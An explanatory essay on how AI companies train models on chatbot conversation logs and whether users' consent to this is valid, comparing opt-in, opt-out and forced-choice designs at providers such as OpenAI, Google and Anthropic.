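# Consent to the use of AI conversation logs for training

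## What interaction logs are and how they train a model

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants keep records of how people use them, and many train their next systems on those records. An interaction log is the stored record of what one person typed, what the system replied, the files they uploaded, their ratings, and technical details such as the time and the device. A person whose logs go into training is a contributor, whether they agreed or just never changed a setting. Some companies use logs only if the person agrees (opt-in). Consumer chatbots are usually opt-out, meaning the company uses the logs unless the person refuses. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six large US developers and found that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default.

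King and colleagues cite a figure of 700 million ChatGPT users in August 2025. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites Similarweb estimates that OpenAI's ChatGPT received 64.5% of visits to chatbot websites at the start of January 2026 and Google's Gemini received 21.5%. Those shares leave out phone apps, but it's a fair guess that OpenAI's and Google's settings determine what happens to most consumer logs.

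### One conversation and its log

Marta, an invented user, is 61 and takes lisinopril for her blood pressure. One evening she asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It replies that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people. She uploads a letter from her hospital clinic and types, "You missed my kidneys, read this." The letter gives her name, date of birth and diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. It also names her consultant and her son, who drives her to appointments. The chatbot then advises her to avoid ibuprofen and ask her pharmacist about paracetamol, and she clicks the thumbs-up on that reply.

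Marta's log holds both questions, both replies, the letter, and the thumbs-up with a note of which reply it belongs to. It also holds much that she never typed. Christakis lists device and browser identifiers, IP address, rough location, timestamps, any facts the chatbot saved in a "memory" feature, and flags from abuse-detection software. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also lists the model's intermediate thinking steps, subscription details, and information from connected apps. The consultant and the son, who both appear in the log, may never have used the chatbot.

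### From storage to the training set

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of how a company trains a model on interaction logs. It describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of a model that plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Other companies probably do something similar, though outsiders can't check.

The company first stores the log, usually under the user's account. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses training and for five years if the user allows it, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

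Developers then filter the logs. Meta runs automatic checks for unsafe content and for what Nie and colleagues call high-risk identifiers before the data reaches any annotator or training run. Marta's letter would presumably fail such a check, or lose its header. Filtering overlaps with de-identification, which means removing names, contact details and similar markers so that a log is harder to link to a person. Companies do this to very different degrees. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic commits to cutting the link between a chat and the user's ID and to filtering or obscuring sensitive data. Of the six developers that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft listed what it removes from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

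Removing the link between a chat and an account can still leave identifying details in the text. A 61-year-old with kidney disease, a named consultant and a son who drives is still quite easy to find. King and colleagues cite interviews in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

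The remaining logs are still far too many to train on, so the company takes a sample. Meta's software converts each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar lists, and removes near-duplicates. Meta then requires that at least 10% of the sample be opening turns and that no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations. Thousands of other prompts closely resemble Marta's question about ibuprofen, so hers is less likely to be kept than an unusual one.

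People also read some logs. Reviewers for Google judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better replies. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before they go to outside contractors, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their history. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. They may also read chats to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters, even if the user has opted out.

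### What each use takes from the log

Providers tend to group all the uses described below under one label, "help improve". Christakis reasonably objects to this, because the uses differ in what they take from a person.

**Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on chosen examples. Each example is a conversation so far plus a reply worth imitating, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that reply more probable. One conversation can supply several examples. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), each reply forms one example, together with everything before it and the user's reaction after it. Marta's log would give two examples if her thumbs-up counts as a reaction.

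Developers often use the user's prompt without the chatbot's original reply. Meta has its models write a batch of new replies to the prompt, scores them, and keeps the best one if it clears a threshold. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also replaced the original replies in a public set of chats with newly generated ones. In one of their methods, a model then rewrites a reply in response to the user's complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the version that drew the complaint. This method would use Marta's question and her remark about her kidneys.

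**A reward model** learns from human ratings to score answers, and developers use its scores to steer the training of another model. The classic recipe needs people to choose between two replies, A and B. The reward model gives them scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5 the prediction is 82%. Training shifts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

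A thumbs-up rates one reply without comparing it to another, so training on ratings is simpler. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people leave in Meta's AI chatbot. Each example contained up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so the team oversampled those until they made up 10% of a million examples.

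In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) graded each reply by what the user wrote next instead of by button presses, using a four-step scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. "You missed my kidneys" would probably count as an error correction, one step up from the bottom. Users can therefore supply ratings without ever pressing a rating button. In February 2026, Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down could bring the associated conversation into training even after the user had opted out.

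**A safety classifier** sorts messages into harmful and harmless, and its training needs examples labeled as one or the other. Marta's log is a useful example of a false alarm, because questions about mixing drugs can look like overdose planning. Anthropic gives reducing false alarms as one reason for asking users to share their chats. It says it may also train its safeguards models on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, whether or not the user has agreed to share them.

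**Measuring product quality** can require the least text. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code-editor company Cursor, describes tracking how often the model's edits remain in a programmer's project and how often the programmer sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Meta also holds back sampled conversations as test questions for new versions. Measurement can overlap closely with training, since Cursor also turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours.

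### Why developers want logs, and what logs are worth

King and colleagues note that developers have already scraped most of the English-language web, and web pages rarely show a person asking for help and then reacting to the response. Companies can pay annotators to fill this gap, but Jin and colleagues argue that annotators judge isolated questions in an artificial setting and that their output grows only with the labelling budget. Jackson and colleagues give a more practical reason to use logs, which is that companies can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but are much worse at simulating the programmer.

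Nearly all the public research relies on a few open datasets, especially WildChat, which records volunteers talking to models that are now very old. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes it as a million ChatGPT conversations that people opted in to sharing between April 2023 and May 2024.

Estimates of how much correction such logs contain differ. Jin and colleagues classed about 27% of WildChat's user messages as retries with feedback, and 83% of those after the fifth turn. Peng and colleagues found that 82% of follow-up messages carried no explicit feedback, 17% carried negative feedback and 1% positive. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since Jin's team also counted messages that merely refine or clarify the request.

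Researchers disagree about how much user feedback helps. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex questions. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the usual evaluation is at fault. They had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of fixed answers from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For the large model, when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

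The point about judges is good, but on real conversations, revisions were evaluated on whether they addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has seen the complaint. The experiment also compared revisions without training a model, so it doesn't overturn the mixed result from Liu's team.

Training on logs lets a company get more of whatever its users' reactions measure. The clearest live evidence comes from Meta, where Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight they put on predicted heart reactions, and tested them with real users. The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28% more, but helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased. Public evidence is less settled on whether logs make a model better at hard tasks. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, found raw user signals so noisy that they took their main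 reward from trained annotators, some of whom rated users' conversations.

It also matters whose logs they are. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the ones with ten times as many distinct users produced better reward models. A small pocket of ratings can weigh heavily too. Some WildChat users had marked the chatbot down for rightly refusing a request, and the team corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of about 186,000. Without that correction, their smaller reward model favoured a proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases; with it, in 90.4%. (It also got worse at favouring helpful answers to innocent requests, from 97.0% down to 72.0%.)

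Companies publish very little about how they use conversations to train their main products. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the process in two sentences and refers readers to other policies. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* names the stages of training but doesn't specify which ones use users' conversations. Google writes that people review "a subset of chats" but doesn't give a number. According to King and colleagues, the policies of Amazon, Meta and Google left unclear whether the companies de-identify chats before training. Even the Meta paper, which discloses an unusual amount, gives no value for *p*, the share of conversations kept after sampling.

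### Consumer and business accounts

All of this applies mainly to personal accounts. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. If an organisation chooses to share its API data, OpenAI uses it to study usage patterns, measure quality, and evaluate and train models. Anthropic has a similar rule for commercial customers, with exceptions for those who join a partner programme and for material sent as feedback. When an organisation agrees to share data, an administrator probably makes the decision, and the employees who typed the prompts may not know.

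Paying for a subscription doesn't by itself keep a user's conversations out of training. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro are consumer plans, and Christakis found training switched on by default for both. Different terms can apply to the same tool. A programmer who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, from a personal Pro account comes under the consumer terms, while a colleague who runs it through the firm's API account doesn't. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which organisations get privacy by default and consumers have to seek it out.

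Whether Marta's log trains a model therefore depends on her account type, a setting she may never have opened, and possibly whether she clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. How does the way a company asks for consent affect the data it gets, if the people who agree under one arrangement bring different problems and corrections from those who would agree under another? And how does it affect the company's right to use that data, when "yes" can mean anything from a deliberate gift to a default setting the user never changed?

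## What makes consent valid, and what users understand

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. If a neighbour takes Marta's car for the weekend, her consent makes it borrowing rather than theft. In *Murky Consent*, the privacy scholar Solove (2024) uses the philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase for this, "moral magic". If Marta consents to training, the company may copy her hospital letter into a dataset, and she has no complaint about the copying. Without her consent, the company needs some other justification.

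People consent to an action under a particular description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. A user might agree to "use my chats to fix wrong answers about medicines" without agreeing to "let a contractor read my hospital letter", even if the company does both with the same log. Many problems with consent to training come from vague descriptions of how the logs will be used.

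The usual conditions for valid consent come mostly from medicine and data protection law. The person asking must disclose what they plan to do and what could go wrong, and the person answering must understand it. Consent must be voluntary, so threats or manipulation make it invalid. It must also be specific, covering a stated use and not others the asker thinks of later. The person must be able to withdraw it. Medicine also requires capacity, the ability to make this kind of decision. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, summarizes much of this in the words "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

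### Four hard cases

Companies ask people to help train future models, and nobody knows yet what those models will do. *Can AI be Consentful?*, a 2025 chapter on consent and generative AI, describes a scope problem and a temporality problem. Roughly, the scope problem is that a model's output can go far beyond anything the person had in mind, and the temporality problem is that the person agrees once but new uses continue to arise.

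People can still consent to unknown uses despite both problems. Marta can lend her neighbour her car without knowing where he will drive, because they both know the limits of a weekend loan. Permission to train "future models" has few such limits. A model trained on Marta's chat might give better advice about kidneys, or it might help an insurer price her policy.

*Can AI be Consentful?* also describes a view of consent from the philosophers Manson and O'Neill, by way of Flick, in which a person who consents waives particular expectations about how others will treat them. By agreeing to training, Marta plausibly waives the expectation that her words stay inside the conversation, but she hasn't waived the expectation that the company won't sell her letter. So a request about unknown future uses could still be specific enough if it listed the expectations at stake, such as whether staff will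 read the chats, whether uploaded files count, and whether other companies can get them.

Consent is also hard to withdraw. Marta can ask for her car back, but a model already trained on her chat may keep what it learned until the company retrains it. A company asking fairly would tell her this before she answers.

**A toggle bundled with new terms.** Suppose Marta opens the app to ask about her knee and sees a window with new terms of service. It has a large "Accept" button and, underneath, a small training toggle that is already on. She clicks "Accept". Nobody forced her, and she could have switched the toggle off. But the same click accepted the terms and left training on, and the company can't tell whether she noticed the toggle. Solove goes further and says that inaction in general "signifies nothing".

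Bundling can also make it harder to refuse. Christakis found that one major provider makes users accept broader reuse of their data to keep the continuity of their chats. In a milder example, Anthropic users who allow training must also accept the much longer storage period, and can't choose only one. There may be engineering reasons for bundling some of these choices. But if a person agrees mainly to keep their chat history, their agreement is weak evidence that they accept training.

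Suppose an accountant uses her firm's chatbot to draft emails, and one evening she asks it how to tell her manager about her depression. The firm has agreed to share its data with the developer. It can waive its own claims over things like templates and internal procedures, but not hers. Asking her directly only partly solves this, since she may say yes to avoid looking difficult. It would help if she could refuse without her manager finding out.

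An employee who pastes a client's files into a personal account also can't consent on the client's behalf to the use of confidential information. In a UK survey reported in *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), 48% of respondents said they would not be at all willing to share work content with a chatbot, even if the task needed it. About half were at least slightly willing.

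Companies' rules on training AI with teenagers' chats varied widely in the policies King and colleagues read in May 2025. Microsoft did not train its Copilot chatbot on data from signed-in users under 18. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Anthropic barred under-18s but didn't require users to verify their age. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from 13 and described no separate treatment for teenagers, so King's team inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

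King et al. write that children can't legally consent to this. Whether their consent could be morally valid is less clear. A 16-year-old may understand a training notice as well as a parent does, and probably better, but it's harder for her to judge what she will mind at 30. Medicine often lets a parent decide for a patient who lacks capacity, but a parent can't assess a set of chats without reading them, and they may include questions the teenager can't ask at home. Microsoft avoids the problem by not training on teenagers' chats. Google's opt-in is better than training by default, though it still depends on the teenager's judgement.

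### What users know

The best evidence on what users understand comes from the UK survey. Malki and colleagues questioned 211 adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. They recruited them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and didn't mention privacy in the advert, so as not to attract people who already worried about it. (One of the five authors works at Google.)

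The team showed everyone a mocked-up settings page and asked what opting out of training would most likely do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that future chats would stay out of training but the model would keep the patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought the company would also remove those patterns, and 10% thought it would keep training on their data regardless.

Respondents understood deletion no better. Asked when the learned patterns would disappear after they deleted all their chats, 43% said immediately or within days, and only 47% said never. These results may overstate what users understand, because the survey began with a short definition of model training, added after some people in the pilot had never come across the idea.

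Although 76% of respondents had heard that companies train on chats, only 29% knew that they could opt out, and 7% had done so. Training worried them least of ten scenarios, and 74% were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Malki's team suspect that many people pictured a vague kind of app improvement. That seems likely, since only 40% had heard that a company's staff might read chats, and people worried much more about scenarios in which their data leaked. Some might still not mind training if they knew more, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

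The results of *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) don't support the claim in its abstract that 76% of users lack a basic understanding of privacy risks. The literature attributes this figure to more than one paper. The study covered 41 people, mostly students and staff from university computer science circles. The only matching number in its tables is the 76% who took at most one protective step when talking to chatbots, which measures behaviour rather than understanding. When asked which of three privacy risks they knew about, 71% of participants picked at least two and only 5% picked none.

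The abstract also reports that 27% didn't understand how providers handle data. In the results, 27% is the share who mentioned, without prompting, that chatbots store and use data, although most of them were unclear about the details. Neither figure is a usable measure of ignorance. The 76% is also easy to confuse with the UK survey's 76%, which means nearly the opposite because it is the share who had heard of training.

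DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) is much larger, with 1,944 US adults, but harder to interpret. DuckDuckGo reports in one place that 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and in another that 53% didn't know or weren't sure that their own conversations are used for training. A person could easily know that training happens without knowing that it's the default. The sample also included people who don't use AI, and DuckDuckGo didn't weight the results, though it used quotas for age, gender and region. These factors could explain much of the gap between its 53% and the 24% of UK users who hadn't heard of training.

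DuckDuckGo also found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training. The UK respondents were calmer, but the two surveys covered different countries and used different wording, and people may be readier to say they are "uncomfortable" than "concerned". DuckDuckGo describes its result as what people feel "once" they know about the practice. If respondents had just answered its questions about subpoenas and lawsuits, those questions could have influenced their answers. The trade news site PPC Land also points out that the report ends by promoting Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's own rival private chat service. None of this makes the 53% wrong, but it isn't strong evidence on its own.

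*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports a US survey of 267 chatbot users, most of them graduates, recruited through social media and personal contacts. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, they averaged 2.30 for feeling well informed about data handling before they start using a chatbot and 2.38 for reviewing the privacy policy. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. Fewer may actually do so, given the 7% opt-out rate in the UK survey.

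*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users, who tended to disagree that their conversations would stay private. So people may keep using a chatbot without believing it protects their privacy. One of Malki's respondents said, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

### How much understanding is enough

If valid consent required full understanding, almost nobody could validly consent to a mortgage or a general anaesthetic. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when a person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. Their paper opens with a 1963 scandal in which researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. A patient who had been told this crucial fact but missed some of the finer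 points would have been in a very different position.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a patient who gets a simple, fair explanation and doesn't bother to follow it, which is hard to blame on the doctor. On this view, a person needs a real opportunity to make a good choice, and what they do with it is largely up to them. A company that explained training in a few plain sentences where it asked for her consent would probably have given Marta that opportunity, even if she skimmed them.

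According to the same encyclopedia entry, a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. Chatbot companies are now in a similar position, because they can read in a published survey that about a third of users may believe that opting out also erases what the model has learned. This mistake makes leaving training on look safer, because users think they can undo it later. A company could correct the mistake with one sentence beside the toggle.

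People probably need to know that the company trains on their chats and files, that staff may read some of them, and that opting out later won't undo earlier training, but they don't need to know how a reward model works. How much more they need to know depends on the stakes. The strict medical standard of consent applies to substantial intrusions. Counting how often a programmer keeps a suggested edit is far less intrusive than that, though training on a hospital letter comes closer. But the company usually has to ask for consent before either side knows what the log will contain.

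A valid refusal requires less understanding than valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a "no" to an operation often binds the doctor even when the patient lacks the information to give a valid "yes". If that carries over to data, a company can't dismiss Marta's opt-out by saying she misunderstood it. Christakis found that two companies treated a thumbs-up as permission to train on a conversation even after the user had opted out. The same principle would count against this practice, because rating one reply is a poor way to reverse an explicit refusal.

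### Why notice and consent fails at scale

Companies in the United States mostly rely on what Solove calls notice and choice, in which they post a privacy notice and treat anyone who doesn't opt out as having consented. Websites began doing this voluntarily in the late 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, backed the idea and wrote in 1998 that people could easily exercise choice by clicking a box. It also took action against companies that broke the promises in their notices.

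Hardly anyone reads privacy notices. A 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, cited by King and colleagues, estimated that reading them would take a person hundreds of hours. With chatbots, it can also be difficult to find the right page. King's team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. For nearly every developer, a secondary document described practices that the main privacy policy left out, so a user who read the whole main policy could still miss the part about chats.

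Shorter notices don't fully solve this. Solove argues that data practices are so complicated that a notice short enough for people to read tends to be too vague to inform them. He also rejects the European approach of requiring people to actively opt in, because people who face requests from thousands of organisations stop thinking about each one. He adds that even experts can't fully predict what an algorithm will do with personal data.

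Solove proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between a yes and a no, and give companies only a weak licence to use the data. Companies would have to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them, and avoid unreasonable risks. Regulators could declare the consent invalid if a company failed to meet these duties. For chat logs, the duty about expectations might matter most. If many users expect opting out to remove what a model has already learned from their chats, a company would have to correct that expectation or find some way to meet it.

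Solove doesn't want regulators to decide everything in advance, because some people do want to trade their data for a discount or a free service, and he thinks autonomy requires leaving them some room to do so. But someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable, so regulators would still make much of the decision under the duties he proposes.

His argument from scale is also weaker for chatbots than for the web. Marta visits hundreds of websites but may use only two or three chatbots, and one clear question from each wouldn't exhaust her. This could change as more ordinary apps add AI features. But his argument from unknown uses applies fully to chatbots, and medical researchers have dealt with a version of it for decades.

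### What medicine does about unknown future uses

A blood sample can be stored for 20 years and then become useful for a test that nobody had invented when the donor gave it. Researchers can't describe that test in advance, and tracking down every donor later is slow and expensive, so they have developed three main ways to ask for consent.

With **broad consent**, a person agrees once to a wide category of research, and a committee or other body reviews particular uses later. UK Biobank, which recruited about half a million people between 2006 and 2010, asked them to agree to health-related research in general. It vets researchers' applications, and participants can withdraw. US federal research rules also permit a form of broad consent. If someone refuses it, an ethics board can't later waive consent to let researchers use that person's identifiable sample.

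**Tiered consent** lets people agree to some kinds of use or sharing and refuse others. A donor might allow cancer research but refuse commercial use, or share data with approved scientists but not with the public. **Dynamic consent** uses a website or app where researchers can describe new projects and ask again, and donors can change their answers. Jane Kaye and colleagues made the case for it in 2015.

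People's answers to consent requests seem to depend partly on which options they see. In a trial published in 2011, Amy McGuire and colleagues randomly gave 323 people who were joining genome studies in Houston one of three consent forms, which offered different amounts of choice about data sharing. At first, 84% agreed to public release of their data. After the researchers explained all three forms and let people change their minds, agreement to public release fell to 53%, while 33% chose a restricted database and 14% refused to share.

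A larger experiment that Saskia Sanderson and colleagues reported in 2017 seems to point the other way. In it, 13,000 patients from 11 US healthcare systems read about an imaginary biobank. About 66% said they would join, and it made no difference whether the biobank used broad or tiered consent. But the question was hypothetical, and only 16% of eligible patients completed the survey. Each patient also saw only one scenario, whereas McGuire's participants compared several. Both results could be right. Broad consent may not put people off, and many who accept it might still choose something narrower if they could.

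Dynamic consent has less evidence behind it. Much of the published research consists of descriptions and pilots from teams that run such systems, so it's hard to say whether people who can revise their choices understand them better or mostly leave them unchanged.

The consent that chatbot companies request is closest to broad consent, but with weaker safeguards. A biobank that uses broad consent limits itself to a purpose such as health research and has someone check that each use fits that purpose. "Improve our models" is a much looser purpose, and the usual training toggle doesn't come with an outside body that could reject a use. A company could add one and promise to ask again before using old chats for anything outside the stated purpose.

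Consent could easily be split into tiers. A user could allow training for safety classifiers but not for fine-tuning, allow training but not human reading, or exclude uploaded files. King and colleagues found that Microsoft already excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, so at least that separation is practical. But tiers would add more toggles to a page that few people open. If only 7% have used a single opt-out, most settings in a menu of six would stay at the company's defaults.

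Dynamic consent might suit chatbots better than it suits biobanks. A donor may not hear from a biobank for years, but Marta opens the app every week, so the company could tell her about a new use and ask for her consent there. If she changes her mind, though, her new answer has to apply to her old chats. Cutting the link between a chat and the user's ID, as Anthropic commits to doing, protects Marta's privacy but could also stop the company from finding her chats in the training set. Biobanks often deal with this by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separate. A chatbot company could do the same, but it would then hold a file linking users to their chats.

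## Opt-in, opt-out and forced choice

Consent designs differ mainly in what happens when a user does nothing. If the user never changes the setting, an opt-in design keeps their logs out of training, while an opt-out design lets the company use them. A forced choice requires the user to answer yes or no before continuing, although the company may have preselected one of the answers. Some companies offer no choice, so users can keep a conversation out of training only by not having it.

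The design matters because so many people do nothing. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users would open the settings to allow training, 7% would open them to refuse, and 88% would never look. The participation rate, meaning the share of people whose logs are available for training, would be 5% under an opt-in and 93% under an opt-out. Users' opinions are the same in both cases, and the 88-point difference comes entirely from people who never stated a preference.

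Products mix these designs, sometimes within a single conversation. In Gemini Live, Google's voice mode, training on transcripts is opt-out and training on voice recordings is opt-in. According to Google, transcripts can be used unless the user turns off a setting called Keep Activity, while recordings are used only if the user turns on another setting. Turning it on also allows training on recordings that Google has already stored. Whatever the user's Gemini settings, Google may use the chat to create anonymised data for improving its services.

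OpenAI has a similar mixture. Training is on by default for personal accounts, and users can turn it off. But OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes an exception for Daybreak sessions, part of a programme that supports more sensitive work. OpenAI may train on those sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, even when the user has turned training off on the same account.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

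For a while Anthropic was an exception among the large US developers. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, allowed training on a conversation only if the company had flagged it for safety review, the user had reported it (for instance through feedback), or the user had explicitly opted in.

At the end of August 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for its consumer plans. New users would choose during signup whether to allow their conversations to be used for training. Existing users got a pop-up that asked them to accept the terms and included a training toggle, which was already on. They could postpone the decision for a few weeks. Heise's *Opt-out required* (2025) gives the deadline as 28 September, while Anthropic now gives it as 8 October. After the deadline, existing users had to choose a training setting to keep using Claude.

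If Marta had switched the toggle off and accepted, Anthropic would have kept her chats out of training and stored them for 30 days, as before. If she had accepted without touching it, Anthropic could have used her new chats for training and stored them for five years. The new setting would have applied to an old chat only if she resumed it, for example by asking a follow-up question in last year's conversation about her kidneys.

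Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, and there is a good case for that. Anyone who wanted to keep using Claude had to answer the question, and they could refuse on the spot and keep their chat history. Christakis considers the opt-out one of the more visible among the five services he studied.

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, instead classes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler wrote the piece for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to the terms of online services. A person who never touched the setting was excluded from training before the change, but included afterwards if they accepted the terms.

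Anthropic's wording supports both the opt-in and opt-out readings. In its summary of the changes, Anthropic says it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". The policy, in a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents, permits training "unless you opt out through your account settings".

The two readings differ on what counts as doing nothing. Users who ignored the pop-up eventually had to answer it or stop using Claude, as in a forced choice, while those who clicked through without reading had their chats included in training by default, as in an opt-out. The most accurate label is probably a forced choice with "yes" preselected. How close it came to an opt-out in practice depends on how many people clicked straight through, and Anthropic could settle that by publishing the number.

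Wheeler is clearly right about the direction of the change, though, because a company that only wanted everyone to answer could have left the toggle unset.

The longer storage period is harder to judge. According to Heise, Anthropic says that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago, and that consistent data over long periods makes models behave more predictably. This is a decent reason for keeping chats longer than 30 days, but a weaker one for keeping them five years, which is at least two and a half development cycles.

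Tying storage to the training answer also gives anyone who notices the link an extra reason to refuse, so it isn't an obvious trick to get more data. But people who click through without noticing have their conversations both used for training and stored for five years.

### What the main services do

Other services are harder to classify because the relevant facts are spread across settings pages and help articles that change often. The table below uses the providers' own help pages where possible, but the rows for Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek rely on older outside reviews and may be out of date.

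Two details in the review by King and colleagues could mislead a reader. They collected policies in May 2025, when Anthropic still used an opt-in, but updated their summary table after the August announcement to list Anthropic as training by default. (A footnote wrongly describes the change as a move from opt-out to opt-in, but the main text is correct.) The same table marks Amazon as "Not Specified", even though the paper concludes that all six developers appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, the team relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface because the written policies didn't address the matter.

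Microsoft says Copilot users can opt out of training at any time, but the control may be hard to find. Office Watch followed Microsoft's directions and could find the setting only in the phone and tablet apps (*How to turn off Copilot model training*).

| Service | Training by default? | Where the control sits | What a rating does after an opt-out | How long the company keeps chats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
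| ChatGPT | Yes | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | No fixed limit for saved chats; up to 30 days for temporary chats | OpenAI, late 2026; King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Yes, for personal accounts | OpenAI's privacy portal; separate switch for full environments in Codex settings | Same as ChatGPT | No separate period given | OpenAI, late 2026 |
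| Gemini | Yes | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | Feedback can release the last 24 hours of chats | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours if off; up to three years if reviewed | Google, July 2026 |
| Claude and Claude Code | Yes, through a preselected toggle | Sign-up screen; Settings, Privacy | Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it | 30 days if training is off; five years if on; up to five years for rated chats | Anthropic, undated; Christakis, February 2026 |
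| Copilot | Yes | Settings, Account, Privacy, Model training | Not specified | 18 months | Microsoft, undated; King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear opt-out | Not specified | As long as Meta considers necessary | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Grok | Yes | On X, under Privacy & Safety; separate settings on grok.com | xAI may train on that conversation | Up to 30 days after deletion | Christakis, February 2026 |
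| DeepSeek | Policy allows it; default unclear | Opt-out promised, but no clear path | Unclear | Unclear | Christakis, February 2026 |

The providers' pages suggest that at least four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, let a rating undo an opt-out or do something similar. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire conversation and may train on this feedback. At Google, feedback sent with Keep Activity off can include everything from the last 24 hours. If Marta had asked about her kidneys at noon and reported a bad recipe at six, both chats could go to Google.

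Users who refuse training also lose more features at some companies than at others. A ChatGPT user who turns training off keeps their chat history. A Gemini user who turns off Keep Activity stops saving future chats to their activity history and loses access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace. Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks for the user, doesn't work with the setting off. Some of these features may need saved chats to function, but a company can save a user's chats without training on them, as OpenAI already does.

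A person can also opt out in one place and still contribute data in another. OpenAI's Codex works inside a programmer's project, and it has one control for training on Codex tasks and another for training on the full environment around them. Opting out in ChatGPT or through the privacy portal doesn't change the environment setting. Grok has separate controls on X and on its own site. X's terms of January 2026 also license X to use prompts and replies "for any purpose", which, according to Christakis, appears to undercut the opt-out.

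Companies differ in how an opt-out affects old chats. OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training. Anthropic also commits to leaving previously stored chats out of future training runs, though not out of runs already under way, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Microsoft made the broadest promise. Its opt-out excludes "past, present, and future" consumer data, according to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), though it's hard to see how that could cover models Microsoft had already trained. A user who opts out late would still do better under Anthropic's or Microsoft's rule than under OpenAI's.

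### Why defaults stick

Psychologists usually say that people stay with a default partly because changing it takes effort, even if only a little. Marta would have to find the right menu, work out what the label means, and do it again in her other chatbot. Opting out is also easy to put off because she wouldn't see the benefit, since her chats would look the same afterwards.

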